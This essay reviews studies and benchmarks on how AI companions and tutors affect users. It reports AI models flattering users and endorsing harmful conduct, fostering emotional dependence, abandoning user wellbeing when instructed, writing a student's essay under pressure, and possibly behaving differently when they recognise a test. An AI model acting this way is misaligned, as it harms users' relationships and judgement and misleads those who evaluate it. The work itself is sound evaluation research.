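It is hard to say whether the AI group lost self-knowledge. Doubt lowers their scores on a measure of clarity, but a 25-year-old who starts to doubt an ill-fitting plan may know himself better than one who doesn't. The trial didn't measure any outcome that could show whether doubt reflected less self-knowledge or more, such as whether people were glad of their choice two years later.

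*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label all 17,930 turns of the conversations, after testing the models' labels against human coders. A turn contained an insight if the participant drew a conclusion about themselves from experience. Insights appeared in 14.6% of participants' turns on the first day, when they talked about their past and their interests, and in 2.8% during planning. These figures are rough because the two human coders agreed only moderately about what counted as an insight. At the end, participants described in writing how, if at all, the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, and about two-thirds of the 106 answers reported no change.

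The agent's behaviour may be part of the reason. It was instructed to avoid being overly agreeable and to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it praised or reassured participants in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. It never challenged more than half of them. The amount of praise made no detectable difference to participants' results, but those the agent pressed more often to decide tended to have greater doubt. Nepal and colleagues are cautious about this finding because the agent asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people may have become doubtful anyway.

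The assistant in *Thinking Assistants* was built to ask questions instead of giving answers. The researchers found differences in how much reasoning people showed in the conversation logs, but people's ratings of their own reflection did not differ significantly. A team relying only on the ratings would have concluded that the design made no difference.

There is better evidence that AI can make self-knowledge worse. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. People discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to validate some people's views and question others', while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Across the experiments, brief conversations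 with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their opinions and more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A political chat provides hardly any evidence about someone's empathy, so most of the rise in self-ratings is probably error, though a higher rating could still be correct for any one person.

### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

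The best-known measures of moral development assess reasoning. In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began to interview boys about moral dilemmas. The most famous dilemma asks whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, when he can't afford it and the druggist who discovered it refuses to lower the price. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, not their verdicts. He sorted the reasons into six stages and held that people move through the stages in order without skipping any.

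| Level | Stage | What matters most in the person's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment |
| | 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good husband, friend or son in others' eyes |
| | 4 | Keeping the law and the social order |
| Postconventional | 5 | Rights, and rules that people could freely agree to |
| | 6 | Universal principles of justice |

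Interviews are slow and need trained scorers, so in the 1970s James Rest turned the idea into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The 1999 version has five dilemmas. For each one, people say what the character should do, rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. The top-ranked consideration earns 4 points and the next three earn 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 50 points across the test. The traditional score, called the P score, is the percentage of points that go to postconventional considerations, so somebody who gives them 20 of the 50 points scores 40. A newer score, N2, also reflects how firmly people reject the lower-stage considerations. A few of the considerations sound impressive but mean nothing, and researchers discard the answers of people who pick too many of them.

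James Rest reported average scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 20s for younger secondary-school pupils, in the 40s for university students and around 65 for doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science. Education therefore seems to change whatever the test measures, and a tutor could plausibly raise the score. It is less clear that the score measures moral development. When Nicholas Emler and colleagues (1983) asked conservative and moderate students to retake the test as a left-wing radical would, their scores rose. The students evidently understood the "higher" reasons but did not share them. Carol Gilligan, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), objected that Kohlberg had based his theory on studies of boys and had placed concern for relationships only halfway up his scale. Women actually score slightly higher than men on the DIT, which weakens the charge of bias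 against women but doesn't answer her other objection, that care is a separate moral outlook rather than a stage on the way to justice.

DIT scores are also only weakly related to conduct. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared ethics professors, who should do very well on such a test, with other professors. The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, such as eating meat, but behaved no better overall. Since the DIT only requires people to recognise good reasons, users could also raise their scores just by spending months with an AI that talks about rights and principles.

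### Humility, honesty and giving

Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, looks like a less partisan goal. Mark Leary and colleagues (2017) measure it with six statements, such as "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong". Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse (2016) use 22, which also cover respect for other people's views. Both scales rely on self-report, so an arrogant person who believes he is humble may score highly. More humility also isn't always better. A woman whose partner constantly tells her that she misremembers things doesn't need an AI that encourages her to doubt her own view.

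*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of a sycophantic AI on intellectual humility in a three-week study. Either flattery doesn't change humility over that period, or self-ratings aren't sensitive enough to detect the change.

Behaviour is harder to fake. In a task by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013), people roll a die in private and receive more money for some numbers than for others. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the group's reports give the lying away. If a third of people report the best-paid number and chance predicts a sixth, then about a fifth of the group would have claimed it whatever they rolled:

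(1/3 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = 0.20

That is enough to compare users of a companion with a control group. Researchers often measure giving with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to hand to a stranger. The result is fragile, as John List (2007) showed when he also allowed people to take money from the stranger and far fewer of them gave any.

A single task can't measure a person's whole character. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Honesty in one setting predicted honesty in another only weakly, with correlations of around 0.2. A team claiming that its tutor makes children more honest would therefore need to test them on several tasks, preferably including some that resemble situations in their ordinary lives.

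### Sycophantic AI and the willingness to repair a quarrel

Advice about quarrels is the most obvious way companions can affect how users treat other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the AI takes the user's side. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered two of its three experiments on people.

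The researchers first tested eleven models between March and August 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, three of Meta's Llama models, two from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model. For each model, they looked at the replies that took an explicit position and calculated the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, since Cheng and colleagues plot it as a difference from the human baseline. On 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. GPT-4o judged the replies to both sets. Typically fewer than a third took an explicit position, so the rates leave out many vaguer answers. The preprint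 reports the same pattern under other ways of counting.

The third set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. This is the most quoted of the three results, but I think it is the least informative, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and choosing at random would have cleared about 50%.

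The experiments on people are stronger. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or faulted them. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how far they agreed with three statements about putting things right.

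| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (about 62%) | −1.34 points (about 28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (about 43%) | −1.04 points (about 21%) |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (about 25%) | −0.49 points (about 10%) |

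The live chat experiment matters most because participants had a stake in it. Its confidence intervals imply effects of very roughly 0.6 SD on how much people felt they were in the right and 0.26 SD on their willingness to repair the relationship. Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly changed these outcomes, so telling users they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain their effects.

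People also rated the sycophantic AI's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and in the live chat were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. "Dependence" in the title mostly refers to this stated wish to return after one conversation, not to the distress at separation that Fang and colleagues measured.

The comparison had no neutral chatbot. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may come from the critical version making people feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as support. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame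 the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Those outcomes aren't the same as willingness to repair, but the result is a reason to doubt that flattery explains the whole effect.

The live quarrels were also ambiguous by design. Nobody knows which participants were at fault, and someone who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise.

Even a sound measure of the intention to repair would be weaker evidence than repair itself. Participants rated how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make the situation better, and change certain aspects of themselves. People can agree with all three statements and do nothing. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that an average change of 0.66 SD in intention led to a change of 0.36 SD in behaviour. At that rate, the effect in the live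 chat would shrink to about 0.14 SD. Participants also gave their ratings minutes after the conversation, when the AI's verdict was fresh.

Cheng and colleagues did look at something closer to behaviour, the messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but people in the imagined quarrels had nobody to send it to. In a better study, researchers would contact participants two weeks later to ask whether they had spoken to the other person. They would also ask the other person, if both agreed, because repairing the relationship depends on both people and only one of them talked to the AI.

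### Whose morality the target would encode

Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of Reddit users as their standard of right and wrong for the forum posts. They checked the results against judgements from paid online workers, and they say their findings probably reflect American norms. Such a standard is reasonable for research, but it is more troubling when a company trains a model to a similar one and gives it to people all over the world. For example, an eldest son might ask his companion whether he may spend his savings on a degree when his parents expect him to support them. Advisers would disagree about whether growth means learning to put himself first or learning not to. A high P score can't show which view is right, because the scale already favours one of them.

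Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer a mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. To answer the objection that this would be paternalistic and impose contested values, they propose that users should choose the mode, see brief reasons whenever the AI pushes back, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels also steer people. Consent helps most when users want to be challenged and less when they never open the settings. It doesn't help other people involved, such as a wife or brother the user is quarrelling with.

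Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) propose an AI tutor modelled on Socrates. In earlier proposals, the user entered his values and the system worked out what he should do. This tutor would instead ask him what he means by "fair", whether his facts are right and whether he would accept the same reasoning from his brother. He would practise reasoning and reach his own conclusion, so people with very different moral views could use the same tutor.

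I find this the most promising option, but it is less neutral than it looks because someone has to choose the questions. "How would your parents feel?" and "What do you want for yourself?" are both fair questions to ask the eldest son, but they push him in opposite directions. A bigot with consistent views would also pass any test of consistency. Getting a model to question people can also be difficult. Nepal and colleagues instructed their agent to challenge people gently, but it almost never did, so a tutor designed to be Socratic may flatter its users in practice.

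Other critics worry that relying on AI may weaken the user's own judgement. Shannon Vallor (2015) argues that moral skill, like any skill, needs practice, and that people who hand moral work to machines may lose it, which she calls moral deskilling. A man who asks his companion how to word every difficult message may send kinder messages but get worse at noticing for himself that someone is hurt. *Reflective Agency*, which draws on Aristotle's ethics and an analysis of six AI journaling apps, raises a similar concern that too much automation in self-reflection can erode people's agency. Defenders of Socratic tutors reply that questions exercise the skill instead of replacing it. They may be right, but a user who examines his conduct only when an AI prompts him still relies on the prompt.

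This part of the dispute can at least be tested. A team could give regular users and a randomly assigned control group a new dilemma to consider without AI, then count how many of those affected each participant mentions and how many objections they raise to their own view. Graders could do this without agreeing on the right answer, but they would have to agree on who counts as affected, and they may not if the dilemma involves an embryo or a farm animal.

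## Benchmarks that score what the AI says

The measures so far all rely on people to fill in questionnaires, forecast their own behaviour or let their friends rate them. A benchmark scores only the AI's replies, so researchers can publish results within weeks of a model's release, but they have to infer how those replies affect users.

### One message, from scenario to score

Suppose the divorced man tells his AI companion, "You're the only one who understands me." One model gives a devoted reply: "That means so much to me. I'll always be here, and I'll never judge you like they do." Another gives a redirecting reply: "I'm glad it helps to talk. I'm an AI, though, and your friends know sides of you that I can't see. Have you told any of them about this?"

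*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes how a message like this becomes a score. The process starts with a behaviour that an observer could spot in a transcript, such as the AI presenting itself as the only one who understands the user. A language model writes three situations in which the behaviour might come up and adapts each for a teenager and an adult. Each of the six scenarios has a persona, a reason for talking and a few planned moves, called anchors. In the man's scenario, an anchor might have him ask in the third turn whether the AI understands him better than his friends do.

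A second model then plays the user for up to six turns. It makes the planned moves but otherwise reacts to what the tested model writes. Without anchors, each model would face a rather different conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues repeated some conversations and checked whether each planned objective came up. The results differed between runs 18.9% of the time without anchors and 6.1% of the time with them.

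Next, an LLM judge applies a rubric to the transcript to determine whether the behaviour occurred. The devoted reply would fail and the redirecting reply would pass, but real transcripts are harder to score. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained about a sister who had responded to work stress with unwanted advice. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The transcript contains both a proper disclaimer and the behaviour the test is meant to detect, so the rubric needs a rule for which one determines the score.

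Researchers then check the judge against people. In ImpactBench, the judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. That sounds better than it is, because two raters who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of 50%, this gives (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.67, which matches the published figure.

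Errors by the judge also distort the scores. If the judge is wrong 16.7% of the time in both directions, a model that misbehaves in 5% of conversations will appear to misbehave in about 20% of them:

0.05 × 0.833 + 0.95 × 0.167 = 0.20

A model that misbehaves in 40% of cases will appear to do so in 43%, while one that misbehaves in 5% will appear to do so in 20%, four times its true rate. This shrinks the gap between them from 35 points to 23. The distortion is greatest for rare behaviours, which include some of the most dangerous ones.

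The way a benchmark combines its verdicts on individual conversations can change how models rank. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count every conversation equally, so sources that contributed more criteria have more influence. When they gave each source equal weight instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth place at avoiding harmful behaviour for the same replies.

### Scoring support for a good life

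Some benchmarks are meant to cover wellbeing as a whole. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from a measure by the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele. Faith is an addition, because VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it.

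Each dimension gets three scores out of 100. One is the share of fixed-answer questions the model gets right. For the second, LLM judges grade its free-text replies to that dimension's questions. The third covers replies to other questions that happen to touch on the dimension, such as retirement advice that suggests talking to one's family. Hilliard and colleagues combine them with geometric means:

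dimension score = (score 1 × score 2 × score 3)^(1/3)

overall score = (product of the seven dimension scores)^(1/7)

The geometric mean lowers a model's total only slightly for one weak score, although it is meant to keep strong scores from masking weak ones. OpenAI's o3 came first in July 2025 with 72, despite scoring 43 for faith. A plain average of its seven scores would have been 73. Doubling its faith score would have raised the total only to about 79. The total falls steeply only when a score is close to zero.

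A bigger problem is that much of the test has little to do with how an AI treats people. Hilliard and colleagues say that more than 75% of the questions have fixed answers, though the shares they list add up to 69%. Many come from a standard knowledge test and cover subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. Knowing anatomy wouldn't help a model answer the lonely man. The rubric for free-text replies also gives the minimum score both to harmful replies and to ones that merely defer to someone else, even though deferring may be right when a user needs a doctor.

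Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) gives newer scores for 36 models. Four OpenAI models lead with 83 to 84: the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the smaller GPT OSS 120B. The rise from 72 is weak evidence that models have become better at supporting users. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83% to 37%, although Gloo had kept its set-up the same. GPT OSS 120B's score rose although its public weights had not changed, partly because the judges counted more of its replies as relevant to other dimensions. For faith, that share rose from 24% to 39%, and Gloo does not know why.

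Gloo also runs a version that grades answers by a Christian worldview. Every model scored lower on it, GPT-5.2 by 4 points and Anthropic's models by 16 to 19. A secular user might well prefer the lower-scoring answers.

### Scoring boundaries

Other designers ask the narrower question of whether the AI encourages users to treat it as a partner or friend. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used psychological theory and user data to list 31 companionship behaviours and write 368 prompts that invite them. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. A devoted reply, for example, counts as reinforcing companionship. All four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

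The original INTIMA evaluation relied on one judge and one sample per prompt. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's ten measures of behaviour to different conversations, in which invented users disclosed something personal. Three judges rated each behaviour in the AI's replies as low, medium or high. All three ratings differed in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected from random ratings. This low rate is reassuring about INTIMA's categories, though judges trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

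Researchers invented INTIMA's prompts. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team first wrote a code of conduct with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Under the code, an AI should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other, and avoid prolonging conversations beyond what the user wanted. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

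A series of language models then searched 3.2 million prompts for opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break the code. After removing duplicates, Huang and colleagues had 322 real messages, and they added 647 rewritten ones. Seven people who tried to tell the two kinds apart did worse than chance. For each message, the benchmark checks only the requirements that at least one of three older models had broken, which makes 3,147 checks on 969 messages. The violation rate is the share of these checks that a model fails, so it would be much lower in ordinary conversations.

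xAI's Grok-4.7 has the lowest rate at 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. GPT-5.5 had 27.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 30.7%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 is only slightly better at 28.6%. DeepSeek's and Qwen's models are at around 60%. Across all 26 models, one of the two most common failures was offering the AI as a substitute for human relationships, which models did in 63% of the relevant checks. The lonely man's message gives a model an easy opening to do this. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 think for longer before answering made no difference.

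Good default behaviour may not last in a finished product, because companies that build companions give the underlying model their own instructions. HumaneBench tests the effect of such instructions. It was made by Building Humane Technology, which Built In describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, the testers ran fifteen models with no special instructions, with instructions to prioritise humane principles, and with instructions to ignore them. Most models did better when told to protect users, but two-thirds turned harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* lists the four that kept behaving well as GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. These models are now old, but the design is worth copying because a company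 that wants more engagement can easily tell a model to disregard wellbeing.

Benchmarks about boundaries can still rank the same models differently. *CAREBench* (2026) tests risks to children, and its failure rates are highest for prompts about relationships with the AI, such as one in which a teenager would rather talk to the AI than to their peers at school. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of all prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.0%, GPT-5.5 failed 21.7% and GPT-5.4 failed 58%. On EUDAIMONIA, however, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6. A parent who read only one of these results could easily choose the wrong model for their purpose.

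### Telling warmth from support

A reply can be affectionate and still ignore what the user said, so Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate affection from attentiveness in *CompanionBench*. Judges grade ten capabilities from 1 to 10. These include recognising emotions, tolerating uncertainty without rushing to fix things, sharing in good news, and "calibrated challenge", which means questioning the user after taking their feelings seriously.

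A model trained on real users' messages plays the user for 20 turns. Each simulated user has private information in three layers and reveals the deeper layers only if the companion earns it. In one example from the paper, a woman getting married next year admits that she is terrified of marriage. She withdraws if the companion answers "Oh sweetheart, that's such a normal thing to feel", because she dreads being told that she is overthinking. She opens up to a companion that says marriage looks to her "less like a leap of faith than like handing over your own say".

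Liu and colleagues tested 28 models with 500 personas in both Chinese and English. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 led in English, with scores too close to rank. Nearly all models were good at basic safety, where the lowest score was 7.56 out of 10. Scores for tolerating uncertainty varied more, from 3.08 to 8.6. Three models built for role-play finished at or near the bottom, so playing a character convincingly seems to be a different skill from supporting someone. The most common failure was offering empty encouragement or forced cheerfulness instead of help.

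The disclosure score is harder to interpret. It correlated at only 0.25 with the judges' overall scores, and models that challenged users more tended to learn less about them. Liu and colleagues compare this with therapy, where interpreting too early can damage trust. But they built the simulated user to open up when a companion behaves as their chosen theories recommend, so if it does open up to such a companion, that mostly confirms that the simulator works.

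### Which ImpactBench scores are real

ImpactBench combines criteria from 26 sources, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark and HumaneBench. In April 2026, an MIT Media Lab project page displayed a wheel of ImpactBench model scores with a note that all of them were "synthetic/simulated for demonstration purposes", so they can't be cited as results. The scores in the October 2026 paper, and in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, come from 48,540 conversations between ten actual models and simulated users. The site calls these findings preliminary.

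ImpactBench has 460 criteria for good behaviour and 349 for harmful behaviour. On average, the models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on both, with 75.1% and 68.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 59.2% and 29.8%. The models differ much more on avoiding harmful behaviour, so that score is more useful for comparing them, and a single combined score would hide it.

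In the tests for emotional dependence, models avoided pet names and endearments in only 13.3% of the relevant conversations, and avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7%. That is one conversation in sixty, from six scenarios and ten models. Failure this widespread is a reason to doubt the second criterion, which may be catching ordinary politeness such as "let me know how it goes". Archiwaranguprok and colleagues have the same worry about a set of criteria on intrusive planning advice, where no model passed a single test for avoiding harm. Outside experts judged the example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments.

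Reviewers also found that the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The scores show how models behave under that kind of pressure, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary user encounters these behaviours.

### Whether warmth counts for or against a model

The devoted reply would fare differently on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | The user's side | What scores well | Likely verdict on the devoted reply |
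|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI | Exam questions and written requests for advice | Correct facts and advice that supports seven dimensions of life | Some credit for support, unless the judge considers it harmful |
| HumaneBench | The same test under three sets of instructions | Protecting wellbeing even when told not to | Poor |
| INTIMA | 368 written prompts | Maintaining boundaries | Reinforces companionship |
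| EUDAIMONIA | Real and rewritten messages to ChatGPT | Following a code against false intimacy | Several violations |
| CompanionBench | A simulated user, 20 turns | Understanding, support and careful challenge | Some credit for validation, a penalty for promising too much |
| ImpactBench | A simulated user, up to six turns | Showing good behaviour and avoiding harmful behaviour | Fails on dependence, may pass on compassion |

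Most benchmark designers would mark the devoted reply down, but they disagree about milder warmth. CompanionBench gives credit for "twinship", a psychoanalytic term for the feeling of being alike, while EUDAIMONIA penalises an AI that uses "we" as if it were human. CompanionBench also treats a user's deeper disclosures as a sign of earned trust, whereas ImpactBench has a criterion against soliciting personal secrets. A skilful companion could satisfy both by listening well without prying, but a company that trained its model to increase disclosure would probably produce one that asks for secrets.

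The rankings reflect these differences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fourth of 28 on CompanionBench in English, although DeepSeek's models break EUDAIMONIA's code in about 60% of checks. GPT-4o came second to last on CompanionBench but broke the code in only about 40% of checks. DeepSeek's model may be both better at emotional support and worse at keeping its distance.

The underlying dispute is whether attachment to an AI is bad in itself. Someone who thinks it is will count endearments as harm even if the user enjoys them. Others think lonely people should take comfort where they find it, and will object that a cool, correct reply may leave a lonely user worse off. Grading more replies can't resolve this, but trials in which people talk to warmer or cooler models can at least show how warmth affects users.

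### Scoring tutors

For tutors, the quickest way to satisfy a student is often to give the answer, so benchmarks have to distinguish helping from teaching. Kaushal Kumar Maurya and colleagues (2025) built MRBench from 192 maths conversations in which a student has made a mistake. They grade the tutor's next reply on eight dimensions:

- whether it recognises that there is a mistake
- whether it shows where the mistake is
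- whether it avoids revealing the answer
- whether it gives useful guidance
- whether the student can tell what to do next
- whether it fits the conversation so far
- whether its tone is encouraging
- whether it sounds human

Suppose a student writes that 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. The reply "You added the denominators, and the answer is 5/4" shows her where she went wrong but leaves her nothing to do. "How many quarters are there in a half?" gives her a next step but doesn't tell her she made a mistake. The two replies could easily get the same overall grade. Maurya and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered questions well but often revealed the solution, and that the LLM judges they tried were unreliable substitutes for human graders. Their benchmark also rewards tutors for sounding human, while EUDAIMONIA penalises artificially human speech. A tutor can sound natural without pretending to be a person,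 but the two benchmarks would give developers conflicting goals.

MathTutorBench, by Jakub Macina and colleagues (2025), tests mathematical skill, understanding of the student and teaching separately. To score teaching, the researchers trained a small model to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. Models that were better at solving problems weren't reliably better at teaching, and models specialised for tutoring tended to lose some problem-solving ability. Teaching also became harder as conversations grew longer.

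ImpactBench suggests that newer general-purpose models still have this weakness. Of its 14 areas, models did worst on learning. They showed the desired teaching behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful kind in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When pressed, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in", though it later refused to invent citations. Models were also 26.7 points less likely to suggest steps for users to try themselves when the users were teenagers than when they were adults. The tests didn't use the learning modes that some products add, so a school's version might do better.

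Even experts find good teaching hard to recognise in a transcript. Several outside reviewers graded the same conversations on four of ImpactBench's criteria, and they agreed least about whether the AI had supported learning step by step. Any two of them gave the same verdict on that criterion only 44% of the time. This disagreement makes it difficult to train a judge to match expert verdicts.

A 2026 study of 10,000 student submissions added two criteria for grading feedback: whether students act on it and whether they apply it correctly. These criteria can change which tutor scores best. If 90% of a tutor's comments are good, but students act on only half of the good ones and apply 60% of those correctly, then only 27% of the tutor's comments are both good and correctly applied. A tutor with fewer good comments could easily do better if students understood them. But a corrected submission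 shows only that a student could follow advice while it was on the screen. An unaided test is needed to find out whether she could solve the next problem alone.

### How far to trust the judge

LLM judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own company. Liu and colleagues measured this bias at 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese. The usual remedy is to use judges from several companies and ignore each judge's scores for its own company's models. But some judges are stricter than others, so a model gains an advantage when the judge excluded from its score is a strict one.

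Suppose two models both deserve an 8. A strict judge gives each 7.5, a neutral judge 8 and a lenient judge 8.5. If the strict judge's company made the first model, its average without that judge is 8.25. If the lenient judge's company made the second, its average is 7.75. The half-point gap comes entirely from who was excluded, and it is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on CompanionBench in English. Liu and colleagues therefore keep all the scores and estimate each judge's leniency along with each model's quality:

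score = quality of the model + leniency of the judge + error

This corrects for strictness but only dilutes favouritism.

ImpactBench is more at risk of favouring models related to those used to build and run it. Claude Opus 5 drafted its criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results. Two GPT-5.6 models, including Luna itself, and two Claude models got the four best scores for good behaviour. These are strong models and may have deserved their scores, but a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing. Huang and colleagues tested EUDAIMONIA this way by replacing their Claude judge with GPT-5.4 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.96).

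The choice of judge matters even more for safety. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested how well 20 models recognise unsafe companion conversations, and their accuracy ranged from 26% for the small Llama-3-8B to 86% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own replies did badly on CompanionBench, so a model can apparently recognise bad replies and still write them.

### From good replies to better lives

A companion that passes every test will make its users better off only if the finished product behaves like the tested model, real people talk to it much as the test's users do, and its replies affect them as the designers expect. It also has to do them more good than whatever else they would have done with their time.

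Benchmarks often don't test the AI as users encounter it. Researchers usually test a model through a developer interface (API), without the instructions, memory and safety filters that a product adds. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, a possibility that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out.

Another weakness is that the tests are short. A hundred devoted replies might persuade the man that his friends aren't worth the effort, though a single one may do little. Huang and colleagues found that models' rankings on opening messages largely carried over to conversations of two to five turns (a correlation of 0.73). But every model they tested on both broke the code in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages, partly because a conversation gave it several chances. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th among the 16 models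 tested on conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th. Both flattered users and imitated human speech more in the conversations. Even CompanionBench's 20 turns cover perhaps one evening. Anderson and colleagues want tests of whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance, but tests with simulated users can't measure regret.

The largest gap in these benchmarks is that they don't measure the effect on people. Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not demonstrated harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that an AI that passes by supporting a user's independence in a transcript may not make the user more independent. CompanionBench also has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a good friend would score 9 or 6.

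Researchers could test the link directly by randomly assigning users to models with different benchmark scores, measuring loneliness and life satisfaction after three months, and checking whether users of the higher-scoring models did better. They would need many models as well as many users, because with only ten models, a correlation between benchmark scores and users' outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, however many people took part. The MIT Media Lab calls linking scores to real outcomes an essential next step, and Liu and colleagues leave it to future work.

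### The case for scoring replies anyway

Defenders of benchmarks reply, with good reason, that nothing else is fast enough to use before release. A three-month trial of a new model would end after its replacement had come out. A benchmark can compare a new version with the old one before anybody uses the new one, and can find problems that the overall score can hide. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower overall violation rate than Claude Opus 4.7 on EUDAIMONIA, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher. A developer who saw this before release could fix it. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the same scenarios after every update.

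Speed is a good reason to use benchmarks to catch bad behaviour, but a much weaker reason to use them to claim that a product improves lives, because a fast measure isn't necessarily a valid one. A company can decide without a trial that its companion shouldn't tell a lonely man that it is better than his sister, but it needs a trial to find out whether he is less lonely months later.

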